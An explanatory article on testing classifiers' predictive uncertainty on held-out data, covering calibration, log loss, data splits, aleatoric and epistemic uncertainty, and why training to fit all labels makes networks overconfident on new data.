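# Measuring a Model's Predictive Uncertainty on a Held-Out Test Set

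## What does it mean to test a model's uncertainty on held-out data?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most modern classifiers give every class a probability. This distribution expresses the model's predictive uncertainty, which is how unsure it is about the outcome for that input. A language model works the same way with many thousands of classes, one for each word or word fragment that could come next. Testing a model's uncertainty on held-out data means comparing its probabilities with the actual outcomes on examples that the developers kept out of training.

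The probabilities matter because people and other systems act on them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence, and a patient should be referred to a doctor when a diagnostic network has low confidence. Both uses require confidence to be low where errors are likely, and often it isn't. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two test photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

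### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score for each class, which is called a logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a network classifies a photograph and produces logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that prediction, 66.5%.

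Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction as "cat" but raises the confidence to 86.7%. With logits of 20, 10 and 0, the confidence is 99.995%. The predicted class depends only on which logit is largest, but the confidence depends on how far that logit is above the others. A network can therefore get the class right and the probability badly wrong. Softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and sum to one, but not how often predictions made with 99.995% confidence will be correct.

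### Loss on the training data and loss on new data

Developers set the network's internal parameters by training. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, use the example of a detector that records bursts of energy, some from electrons and some from protons. A simulator supplies many bursts with the right label attached. A loss function scores each prediction against its label, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to bring down the average score. That average over the $n$ training examples is the training loss, or empirical risk:

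$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. Choosing the model for which this number is lowest goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

The physicist cares instead about the expected loss, or risk, which is the average loss over every burst the detector might record, weighted by each burst's probability.

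$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell\big(y, f(x)\big)\big]$$

Nobody can calculate the generalization error exactly because, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* points out, that would take either the precise probability distribution of the data or an endless supply of samples from it. In practice, we estimate it by applying the same averaging formula used for training error to examples that weren't used in training.

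The training loss cannot substitute for the expected loss, because the training algorithm chooses parameters to make the training loss small. The difference between the two losses is the generalisation gap. A model that is flexible enough can reach zero training loss while its expected loss stays large, which is the textbook case of overfitting. However, Duarte and colleagues note that some very large networks fit their training data exactly and still classify new data accurately. For these networks, high accuracy on new data does not show whether the predicted probabilities are good.

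The usual loss for training classifiers is the log loss, which also goes by the names cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood. For a single example it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class:

$$\ell = -\ln p_y$$

If the photograph above shows a cat, the network with 66.5% confidence has a loss of 0.41. If it shows a fox, the loss is 2.41. The network with 99.995% confidence has a loss of about 0.00005 for a cat and 20 for a fox, because log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. Guo and colleagues note that the expected log loss over the whole population reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so in principle minimizing it favors accurate estimates of uncertainty. But this guarantee applies to the expected loss. On a finite training set where each input appears once with one label, the lowest possible log loss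 is zero, and a model approaches it by giving every recorded label a probability close to one.

### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions that it makes with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration requires

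$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in each of a set of answers and 80% of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points on that set. If 99% were right, it would be underconfident by 4 points.

A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

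Calibration is also a property of a group of predictions, not of a single prediction. A photograph either shows a cat or does not, so one outcome cannot confirm or refute a probability of 66.5%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her particular case, which an average over all patients does not tell her.

### Four sets of data and their jobs

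*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), by Moritz Hardt, says that machine learning depends on "one simple trick", splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Work on uncertainty needs a finer split, because developers make several kinds of decisions while building a model, and each one fits the model a little more closely to the data used to make it.

Developers use the training set to fit a model's parameters and the validation set to choose between versions of the model, which may differ in network size, learning rate, or when training stops. If a developer tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, that version probably scored well partly by luck, so its score overstates how good the model is.

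The calibration set is used to correct the probabilities of a model whose parameters are already fixed. If answers given with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, a simple function can map 95% to 80%. This function must be fitted on data from outside the training set. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, explains that a classifier does better on its own training examples than on new ones, so a correction fitted to the training examples would produce probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than they should be. When data are scarce, scikit-learn divides them into several parts, trains on all but one, fits the correction on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been left out once. Guo and colleagues allow the same set to be used for both validation and calibration, which is common practice.

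Last comes the test set, which serves to judge the final result once. Duarte and colleagues insist that developers never use it to make decisions about the model; repeated peeking gradually turns it into another validation set. The test set must also resemble the data on which people will use the model, down to the mix of classes. Suppose a physicist trains a detector classifier on equal numbers of signal and background events, and it gives one event a 90% probability of being signal. In an experiment where only one event in a hundred is signal, Bayes' theorem turns that same evidence into a probability of about 8%. A test set with the balanced mix would show good calibration and would mislead anyone who ran the experiment. (Usage varies, and some authors swap the words "validation" and "test".)

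### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each classify the same 1,000 held-out emails as spam or not spam, and each gets 900 right. Model A has 90% confidence in every answer, and Model B has 99.99%. Ranked by accuracy alone, the two models would be tied.

The two models differ greatly in how far their confidence can be trusted. If Model B's confidence of 99.99% were accurate, it would make one error in 10,000 answers, or an expected 0.1 errors in this test. It made 100, a thousand times as many. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 9.99 percentage points, while Model A's confidence equals its accuracy. The average log loss is also higher for Model B, at 0.92 compared with 0.33 for Model A, and nearly all of Model B's loss comes from its 100 confident mistakes. Suppose an office has a person check every email on which the classifier's confidence is below 99%. The person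 would check every email with Model A, which is tedious but safe, and none with Model B, so all 100 errors would go through.

The office might not have spotted the problem in the training data. Suppose Model B classifies every training email correctly, again with 99.99% confidence. Its accuracy there is 100%, so its calibration gap is only 0.01 percentage points. If Model A also classified every training email correctly, but with 90% confidence, it would look underconfident by ten percentage points. The office would then rank the two models in the wrong order if it compared their calibration on the training set.

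Real networks behave much like Model B. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained an image network on 10,000 small synthetic pictures of cars and trucks, going through the set 100 times. By the end, its error rate and calibration error were both approaching zero on the training pictures, but on held-out pictures its calibration error had risen close to its error rate. As with Model B, this happens because when nearly every confidence is close to 100%, the gap between confidence and accuracy is about the share of wrong answers.

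Carrell and colleagues go further, reporting that networks are typically well calibrated on their training sets throughout training, even while they still make many errors there. If so, a good calibration result on the training set is close to uninformative, since nearly every network would get one. They concede that there are exceptions, and *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) reports one. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs, calibration error on the training data rose partway through training before falling again. Both groups find that networks are well calibrated on the training data by the end of training. The starkest gap between training and test calibration in the 2026 experiments came with Muon, a recent algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters, where calibration error fell nearly to zero on the training data but stayed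 high on the test data. Confidence keeps growing after a network has fitted its training labels because of the log loss itself.

### Randomness and ignorance

Model A's 90% confidence matches its accuracy on the test set, but the test doesn't show why Model A isn't certain. Perhaps one email in ten is ambiguous, so that no model with the same information could do better, or perhaps Model A hasn't learned enough about spam.

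Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice, and the second epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers. Will this coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili would give 50% to each answer in both cases. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, because it would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because a dictionary would remove it. Neither a single probability nor calibration distinguishes the two. A person who guesses at a hundred such Swahili questions with 50% confidence and gets about fifty right is as well calibrated as one who calls a hundred coin flips.

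The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the landing better than chance, so what counts as randomness depends on which facts the analysis includes. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the field uses the two terms incoherently, applying each to several distinct mathematical quantities. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives the example of a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close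 to zero if it means the number of hypotheses that remain.

It is safer to define epistemic uncertainty by its source, as ignorance of the true probabilities, and to treat what would remove it as a separate question. Many authors define it instead as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, but that definition also fails in some cases. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and yet remains after any amount of the kind of data the model meets in use, although one observation of a different kind would remove it. For example, a person who reads only English newspapers may never learn what the Swahili word "kichwa" means, but could find out by looking it up once in a dictionary.

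## Why does fitting the training data make a model overconfident?

A model can lower its log loss on the training data by getting more answers right or by giving higher probabilities to answers it already gets right. Once it classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss only by raising those probabilities, and they can keep rising for as long as training runs. Logistic regression, a classifier for two classes, is simple enough to allow exact proofs of how training proceeds after that point.

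### Log loss keeps the weights growing

Logistic regression gives each feature of the input a weight, for example one weight for each word that might appear in an email. It adds up the weighted features to get a score, $w \cdot x$. The two classes have the labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the model's probability for $+1$ is $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$. The score equals the difference between the two classes' logits, so the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the other one, is $m = y\,(w \cdot x)$. The margin is positive when the model is right, and the log loss depends on nothing else:

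$$\ell(m) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.313 and a margin of 5 gives 0.0067. As the margin grows, the loss and its slope, $-1/(1+e^{m})$, both approach zero but never reach it. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Because the slope is never zero, the weights keep moving for as long as training continues.

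Training data are separable if some set of weights gives every training example a positive margin. Doubling those weights doubles every margin, which lowers the loss on every example without changing any prediction, so no finite set of weights can be the best one. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with small enough steps makes the weights and every training margin grow without limit. From any starting point, a small move in the direction of the separating weights raises every margin and so lowers the loss, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite weights. But gradient descent does drive the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if the weights grow without limit.

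The same authors work out where the weights go. After $t$ steps,

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every data set. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Geometrically, it puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Those examples determine the direction because an example with a large margin $m$ pulls on the weights with a force of about $e^{-m}$. An example with margin 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with margin 10. The shrinking pull also explains the logarithm. If a margin grows at a rate of about $e^{-m}$, then $e^{m}$ grows in proportion to $t$, and $m$ grows like $\ln t$.

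Soudry and colleagues extend the result to many classes with a softmax output. For deep networks, their proof covers only the case where a single layer is trained and the rest of the network has settled into a fixed pattern of activity. In one of their simulations, the weights trained with Adam, a popular training algorithm, ended up pointing in a different direction from the maximum-margin solution. Overconfidence doesn't depend on the direction, because any algorithm that drives the training log loss to zero has to make every training margin grow without limit.

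### An example with fixed accuracy

Suppose every training example has the same margin, $s$. On new examples, the model classifies 90% correctly, also with margin $s$, and misclassifies the other 10%, with margin $-s$. Scaling up the weights raises $s$ without changing any predicted class, so accuracy on new examples stays at 90%.

| $s$ | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Confidence minus test accuracy |
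|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.413 | −16.9 points |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.507 | +9.3 points |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 1.000 | +10.0 points |

The training loss falls all the way down the table. The test loss falls at first, since a model with 73% confidence and 90% accuracy is underconfident and larger weights improve its probabilities. Then it rises, and by $s = 10$ it has tripled from its lowest value. (Models A and B in the earlier spam example could be this one model, stopped at $s = 2.2$ and at $s = 9.2$.)

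The turning point follows from a short calculation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate on new examples, here 0.1. The loss on a wrong answer is $\ln(1+e^{s})$, which equals $s + \ln(1+e^{-s})$, so the average test loss is

$$L(s) = \ln\left(1+e^{-s}\right) + \varepsilon s$$

Its first term is the training loss. The second is the price of being wrong, and it grows in proportion to $s$. Differentiating gives

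$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} - (1-\varepsilon) = \text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

The slope of the test loss therefore equals the calibration gap. The loss is lowest where confidence equals accuracy, and any further growth in the weights increases it. As $s$ increases, confidence tends to 100% and the gap tends to $\varepsilon$, the test error.

Overconfidence keeps growing during training, but slowly, because margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from $s = 5$ to $s = 10$ takes about 150 times as many steps. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin solution misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss grows at least as fast as $\ln t$. They also saw the validation loss of a network trained on CIFAR-10 rise from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

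They conclude that a rising validation loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and that developers should use the validation error to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for anyone who needs only the predicted class, but bad advice for an office that has a person check low-confidence emails. In the example above, the model's answers never change, and the test loss rises only because its probabilities are increasingly wrong.

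### Stopping before the weights grow too large

If training for too long causes overconfidence, stopping sooner should help. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that it does, in a setting where the true probabilities are known.

The inputs are assumed to follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose variances have a finite sum. The labels come from a logistic model with true weights $w^*$, so the probability of label $+1$ at input $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-w^* \cdot x})$. The model being trained is also logistic, and only its weights are unknown. The labels are noisy, so even someone who knew $w^*$ would make errors at a rate that does not shrink as the data grow. The model is also overparameterised: the inputs vary in at least as many independent directions as there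 are training examples. For any labels, some set of weights therefore fits them, so the training data are separable even though the population they come from is not.

Wu and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true probability at each input. This is stricter than comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies, since a model could pass that test by giving every input the average probability. Under their assumptions, the calibration error is at most half the excess log loss, which is the amount by which the model's expected log loss exceeds that of $w^*$. The model's probabilities therefore approach the true ones if the excess log loss goes to zero.

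Their main theorem does this for gradient descent with small steps and a suitable stopping time. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, and up to a constant factor, the excess log loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\lVert w^*_{0:k}\rVert^2\}\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}} \; + \; \lVert w^*_{k:\infty}\rVert_{\Sigma}^2$$

Here $w^*_{0:k}$ keeps the $k$ components of the true weights that contribute most to the score, and $w^*_{k:\infty}$ is the rest. The first term is the error from estimating $k$ components with limited data. The second is the variance of the part of the true score outside those components. If $k$ grows slowly enough as $n$ grows, both terms go to zero. So early-stopped gradient descent approaches the true probabilities in every problem that meets the assumptions on the inputs and labels, even when the model has far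 more weights than examples.

Wu and colleagues prove that as training converges, with the weights growing without limit while their direction settles, the expected log loss goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Collecting more data doesn't prevent this as long as the model remains overparameterised and is trained to convergence.

Fitting all the training labels can also reduce accuracy. In some of these problems, every classifier that does so has an error rate above the best possible one by at least an amount of order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Halving that bound requires increasing the number of examples from $n$ to $n^4$, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Rescaling the weights cannot reduce this excess error, because it comes from their direction.

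A simulation followed the whole course of training with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 training examples. The input variances were 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the true weights were 1 in the first 100 dimensions and 0 in the rest. When gradient descent stopped at a well-chosen early point, the log loss and error rate on the population were close to the best possible. Both rose once it began to interpolate the training data.

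In the theorem, training stops when the training loss first falls to the level that $w^*_{0:k}$ would reach on the same data. A second theorem, which gives a faster rate under stronger conditions, uses the level that $w^*$ would reach. This makes sense because a model that fits the training labels better than the true probabilities do must be fitting noise. But $w^*$ is unknown outside a simulation. Wu and colleagues say their early-stopped algorithm is not practical, and that the theorem is a guarantee for gradient descent with an optimally tuned stopping time. Developers usually stop where the validation loss is lowest, which the theorem does not cover.

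In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) study two overlapping Gaussian clusters whose labels flip at random with a fixed probability. They stop training when the weights reach four times the length of the ideal weights, and prove that for a broad family of input distributions no method can achieve a better rate of error. This rule also depends on knowing the answer in advance, and they explain that rules based on data alone are best understood for regression and harder to justify for noisy classification. Their guarantee covers the error rate but not the predicted probabilities. No logistic model could match the true probabilities here. If 10% of labels flip, neither label ever has a true probability above 90%, but a logistic model's probability approaches 100% far from the boundary.

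Penalising the length of the weight vector has a similar effect to early stopping. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ with the weights that minimise the training loss plus $\frac{1}{2\eta t}$ times their squared length. The two weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and the early-stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, which is the same problem as choosing when to stop.

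### Memorised label noise

As a model's weights grow, its predictions become more confident. A flexible model can also learn noisy labels as if they were correct.

Suppose that 70% of a group of blurry photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, with no visible difference between them. The right probability for "cat" is then 70%. If the training set held ten identical copies of one such photograph, seven labeled "cat" and three labeled "dog", the average log loss for a predicted probability $p$ of "cat" would be $-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.611, so training would lead the model to the right probability.

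Real photographs differ in their pixels, and a large enough network can use these incidental differences to give each photograph its own label with almost 100% confidence. The loss then falls from 0.611 towards zero. The network now gives "cat" a probability near 100% for the seven photographs labelled "cat" and near 0% for the three labelled "dog", instead of 70% for all ten.

If the network labels each new photograph by copying the label of the most similar photograph it has memorised, it will predict "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. It will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while its confidence may be close to 100%. A network that always predicted "cat" would be right 70% of the time, so memorising would have harmed both accuracy and calibration.

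*Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) found that real networks can behave much like the copying one. Nakkiran and Bansal labelled CIFAR-10 photographs as either "animal" or "object", and gave 30% of the cats the wrong label. The labels did not identify which animals were cats. After training until it fit every label, the network classified about 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, and it classified other animals almost normally. The experiment shows that memorised label noise can affect predictions on new images. It doesn't show how confident those predictions are, because Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only the predicted classes.

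Interpolation does not always have this effect. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, trained five kinds of classifier on 4,096 examples with either a 10% or a 20% chance of a flipped label. All five fit the training labels almost perfectly, and he proves that every interpolating model retains the same amount of information about the noise. But on new examples, a fully grown decision tree exceeded the best possible error rate by 13.1 percentage points, while a random forest, which averages many trees, exceeded it by only 0.5 points. Averaging kept the memorised labels from influencing most new predictions. Even the best possible classifier is wrong 15% of the time on this task, so a random forest that gave every answer nearly 100% confidence would still be overconfident by about 15 points.

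Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, analyse the predicted probabilities directly. They assume that the model fits every training example with a clear gap between the true class's logit and the others. They also assume that, around a good share of training examples, the true class's logit changes little over short distances, so the model is also highly confident at points near those examples. Where two classes overlap and each has a true probability of 50%, the model will then give close to 100% to the class of whichever training example is nearby.

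Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number to soften the probabilities, provably cannot repair this overconfidence, even if the number is chosen with knowledge of the true probabilities. Accounting for the wrong answers where two classes overlap requires softer probabilities, but softening spreads probability over every class, while the correct forecast divides it between those two. With many classes and a substantial overlap, the scaled model is no better than one that gives all classes equal probability.

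Label noise can also make a model underconfident. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), models trained on clean labels had a mean confidence 6.6 points above their accuracy. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, confidence was 12.3 points below accuracy, and with 40% it was 24.3 points below. A model that learns the average of its noisy labels instead of memorising each one will give lower probabilities. But the experiment can't show how much of the change came from this effect, because the developers also fitted the temperatures on data with the same wrong labels. Each noise level had only one training run.

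### Regression models that predict their own variance

Models that predict a number can become overconfident by a more direct route. Some of them output both a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each input, which together describe a Gaussian distribution over possible outcomes. Their log loss for an outcome $y$ is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(2\pi\sigma^2\right) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

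The first term penalises a variance that is needlessly large, and the second penalises one that is too small for the error. For a training error of size $r$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2 = r^2$. A flexible model can bring its training errors close to zero, which brings the best variance close to zero too. That variance is too small if errors on new data are larger.

Suppose a temperature forecasting model fits its training days to within 0.1 degrees and learns to predict a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. On new days its forecasts are off by 2 degrees, or 20 predicted standard deviations, and its loss is about 199. With the same forecasts and a predicted standard deviation of 2 degrees, the loss would be 2.1.

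The training loss here has no lower limit, whereas in classification it can't fall below zero. With training errors of 0.1 degrees and the variance that best matches them, the loss is −0.88. With errors of 0.001 degrees it is −5.5, and it keeps falling as the errors shrink. Using one shared variance for all inputs doesn't help, because its best value is the average squared training error, which also goes to zero. A developer can impose a minimum variance, but can't tell what it should be from training errors that are close to zero.

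### Perfect test accuracy, and overconfidence without interpolation

Weight growth causes overconfidence only if the model also makes errors on new data, either because the labels are noisy or because it has learned the wrong boundary. If it makes no errors, $\varepsilon = 0$ in the formula for the test loss, so the rising term disappears and the test loss falls to zero along with the training loss. The model's confidence approaches 100%, which matches its accuracy.

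A small validation set can make a model appear to belong to this harmless case. If a model errs on one in 1,000 examples, a validation set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none of its errors. The validation loss would then keep falling as the weights grew, even after the expected loss had begun to rise.

A more serious challenge is that a model can be overconfident without interpolating its training data. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studies logistic regression with many more examples than weights. As in Wu and colleagues' work, the inputs are Gaussian and the labels come from a true logistic model. But here the training data are not separable, so the training loss has its minimum at finite weights and there is no need to stop early.

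The fitted model is still overconfident. Bai and colleagues let the number of weights $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together while keeping $d/n$ fixed at a small value. They prove that for every predicted probability $p$ between 50% and 100%, the true frequency is lower than $p$ by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

Fitting the training data makes a model overconfident because the fitted weights contain error, and an error in direction alone is enough. Suppose the true and fitted weights both have length 1 but point 30 degrees apart. At inputs where the fitted score is 2, the model predicts a probability of 88%. The true score at those inputs averages only 2 × cos 30°, or 1.73, which corresponds to 85%. The true score also varies among these inputs. Because the logistic curve flattens as it rises, below-average scores lower the true frequency more than above-average scores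 raise it, which brings it to about 84%.

Simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples matched the theory closely, and the overconfidence grew as the number of examples fell. Bai and colleagues also found overconfidence in ordinary logistic regression trained on 25,000 photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 pixel values as features, so the effect doesn't require Gaussian inputs. They note that penalizing the length of the weight vector will generally reduce the error, as long as the penalty doesn't turn the vector too far from the true direction.

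This overconfidence is milder than the kind that comes from interpolation. It shrinks in proportion as examples are added, whereas the gap in the fixed-accuracy example approaches the full test error. It also depends on the number of weights growing with the data. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, classical statistical theory applies, and the small remaining error is about equally likely to be overconfidence or underconfidence.

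Fitting can also make a model underconfident at some probabilities, depending on the curve that turns scores into probabilities. Bai and colleagues prove that overconfidence occurs at every confidence level when this curve bends downwards for all positive scores, as the logistic curve does. They also construct a curve that bends upwards at first, and show that a model trained with it and a matching loss is underconfident at some probabilities. In their simulation, this happened only for predicted probabilities between 50% and 51%.

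## What happens to confidence on new data as training continues?

The theory for logistic regression predicts that once a model fits its training data, further training keeps lowering its training loss but raises its loss on new data, even if it makes no extra mistakes. The proofs don't cover whole deep networks, so researchers have recorded loss, error rate and calibration on training and test data throughout training. Most of these experiments measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. An ECE of 0.05 means an average gap of five percentage points.

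### Test loss rises while test error falls

Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. By 2017, networks were much deeper and more accurate, but their confidence was often too high.

Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer ResNet through training on CIFAR-100 to see when the problem arose. After 250 epochs, or passes through the training set, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a tenth. Error and log loss on the test set both dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, the log loss rose again while the error fell from 29% to 27%.

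Unlike the logistic regression model in the fixed-accuracy example, whose answers never changed, this network was getting better at choosing the class and worse at giving the probability. Invented numbers show how both can happen at once. Suppose a network misclassifies 290 of 1,000 test images with an average loss of 3, and classifies the other 710 correctly with an average loss of 0.3. Its test loss is 1.08. Later it misclassifies only 270, but its average loss on those images is 5, while its average loss on the 730 correct images has fallen to 0.05. Its test loss is now 1.39, although it makes 20 fewer mistakes.

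Guo and colleagues also varied network size by adding layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) and adding filters to a 14-layer ResNet. Both changes raised the ECE substantially, though larger networks can make fewer errors. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues attribute the increase to larger networks reaching a lower training loss, which makes them more confident on average. Batch normalisation, which keeps the values passing between layers in a steady range, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. They say they cannot claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

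In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, dividing the learning rate by 10 after epochs 150 and 250. To find which test images caused the rising loss, they computed the test loss at each epoch separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. After epoch 150 the average test loss rose markedly, entirely because of the misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. Test ECE rose over the same period. The predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a single class in both groups, so the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones, like the model in the fixed-accuracy example.

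The two groups of images change during training, which could distort this comparison. If a network learns to classify the easier images in the misclassified group correctly, only the harder ones remain, and the group's average loss goes up even if the network's probabilities for those images stay the same. But moving images between groups could not raise the average loss over all test images, which also went up.

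### Stopping early costs accuracy

Stopping training when confidence is best calibrated can give a less accurate model, because accuracy is often still improving at that point. Mukhoti and colleagues saved three versions of their network, from the points in training with the best validation ECE, the best validation loss and the best validation accuracy. Stopping at the best validation ECE improved the test ECE but gave a significantly higher test error. They conclude that no stopping point gives both the best calibration and the best accuracy.

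Weight decay, which penalises large weights, involves a similar conflict. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with penalties of different strengths. Calibration kept improving as they strengthened the penalty, well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore tend to set it too low for good calibration.

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed changing the loss instead. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability of the true class, $p_y$, approaches one:

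$$\ell = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_y$$

The developer chooses the value of $\gamma$ in focal loss. With $\gamma = 2$, focal loss is a quarter of log loss when the true class has a probability of 50%, and a hundredth when it has a probability of 90%. Raising a probability that is already high therefore reduces the loss much less than it would under log loss. In ResNet-50 networks trained with focal loss, the test loss stayed low to the end of training. At each of the three stopping points, focal loss gave a lower test error and a lower test ECE than log loss.

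The lengths of the weight vectors support the explanation that growing weights cause overconfidence. At first, the last layer had larger weights in the networks trained with focal loss than in the network trained with log loss. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, when the log-loss network also started to become miscalibrated.

### The calibration generalisation gap

Test error is often split into the error on the training data plus the difference between training and test error. Carrell and colleagues do the same for calibration:

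$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \big|\,\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\,\big|$$

The last term is the calibration generalisation gap. The inequality holds for any two numbers, so it explains nothing by itself, but they also found that networks are usually well calibrated on training data. If the first term is close to zero, almost all of a network's calibration error on new data comes from the gap.

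The researchers followed a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, on 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks. For roughly the first 1,000 batches, the network misclassified more than 20% of the test pictures, but its confidence was suitably low, and its expected calibration error (ECE) stayed below 0.05 on both training and test pictures. Test ECE stopped decreasing at about batch 608 and began to rise while test error was still falling. By batch 992, most of the network's predictions had a confidence of 90% or more, and by batch 4,032 most were in the highest confidence group.

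In a parallel experiment, Carrell and colleagues trained the network on new pictures in every pass, a million in all, instead of the same 10,000 a hundred times. The two runs had similar test ECE until about batch 500. After that, test ECE rose in the run with repeated pictures and went to zero in the run with fresh ones. Long training therefore does not cause overconfidence by itself. When every picture is new, each batch works like held-out data until the network trains on it, and memorising it does not lower the loss on the next batch. The network can lower its loss over time only by giving better probabilities.

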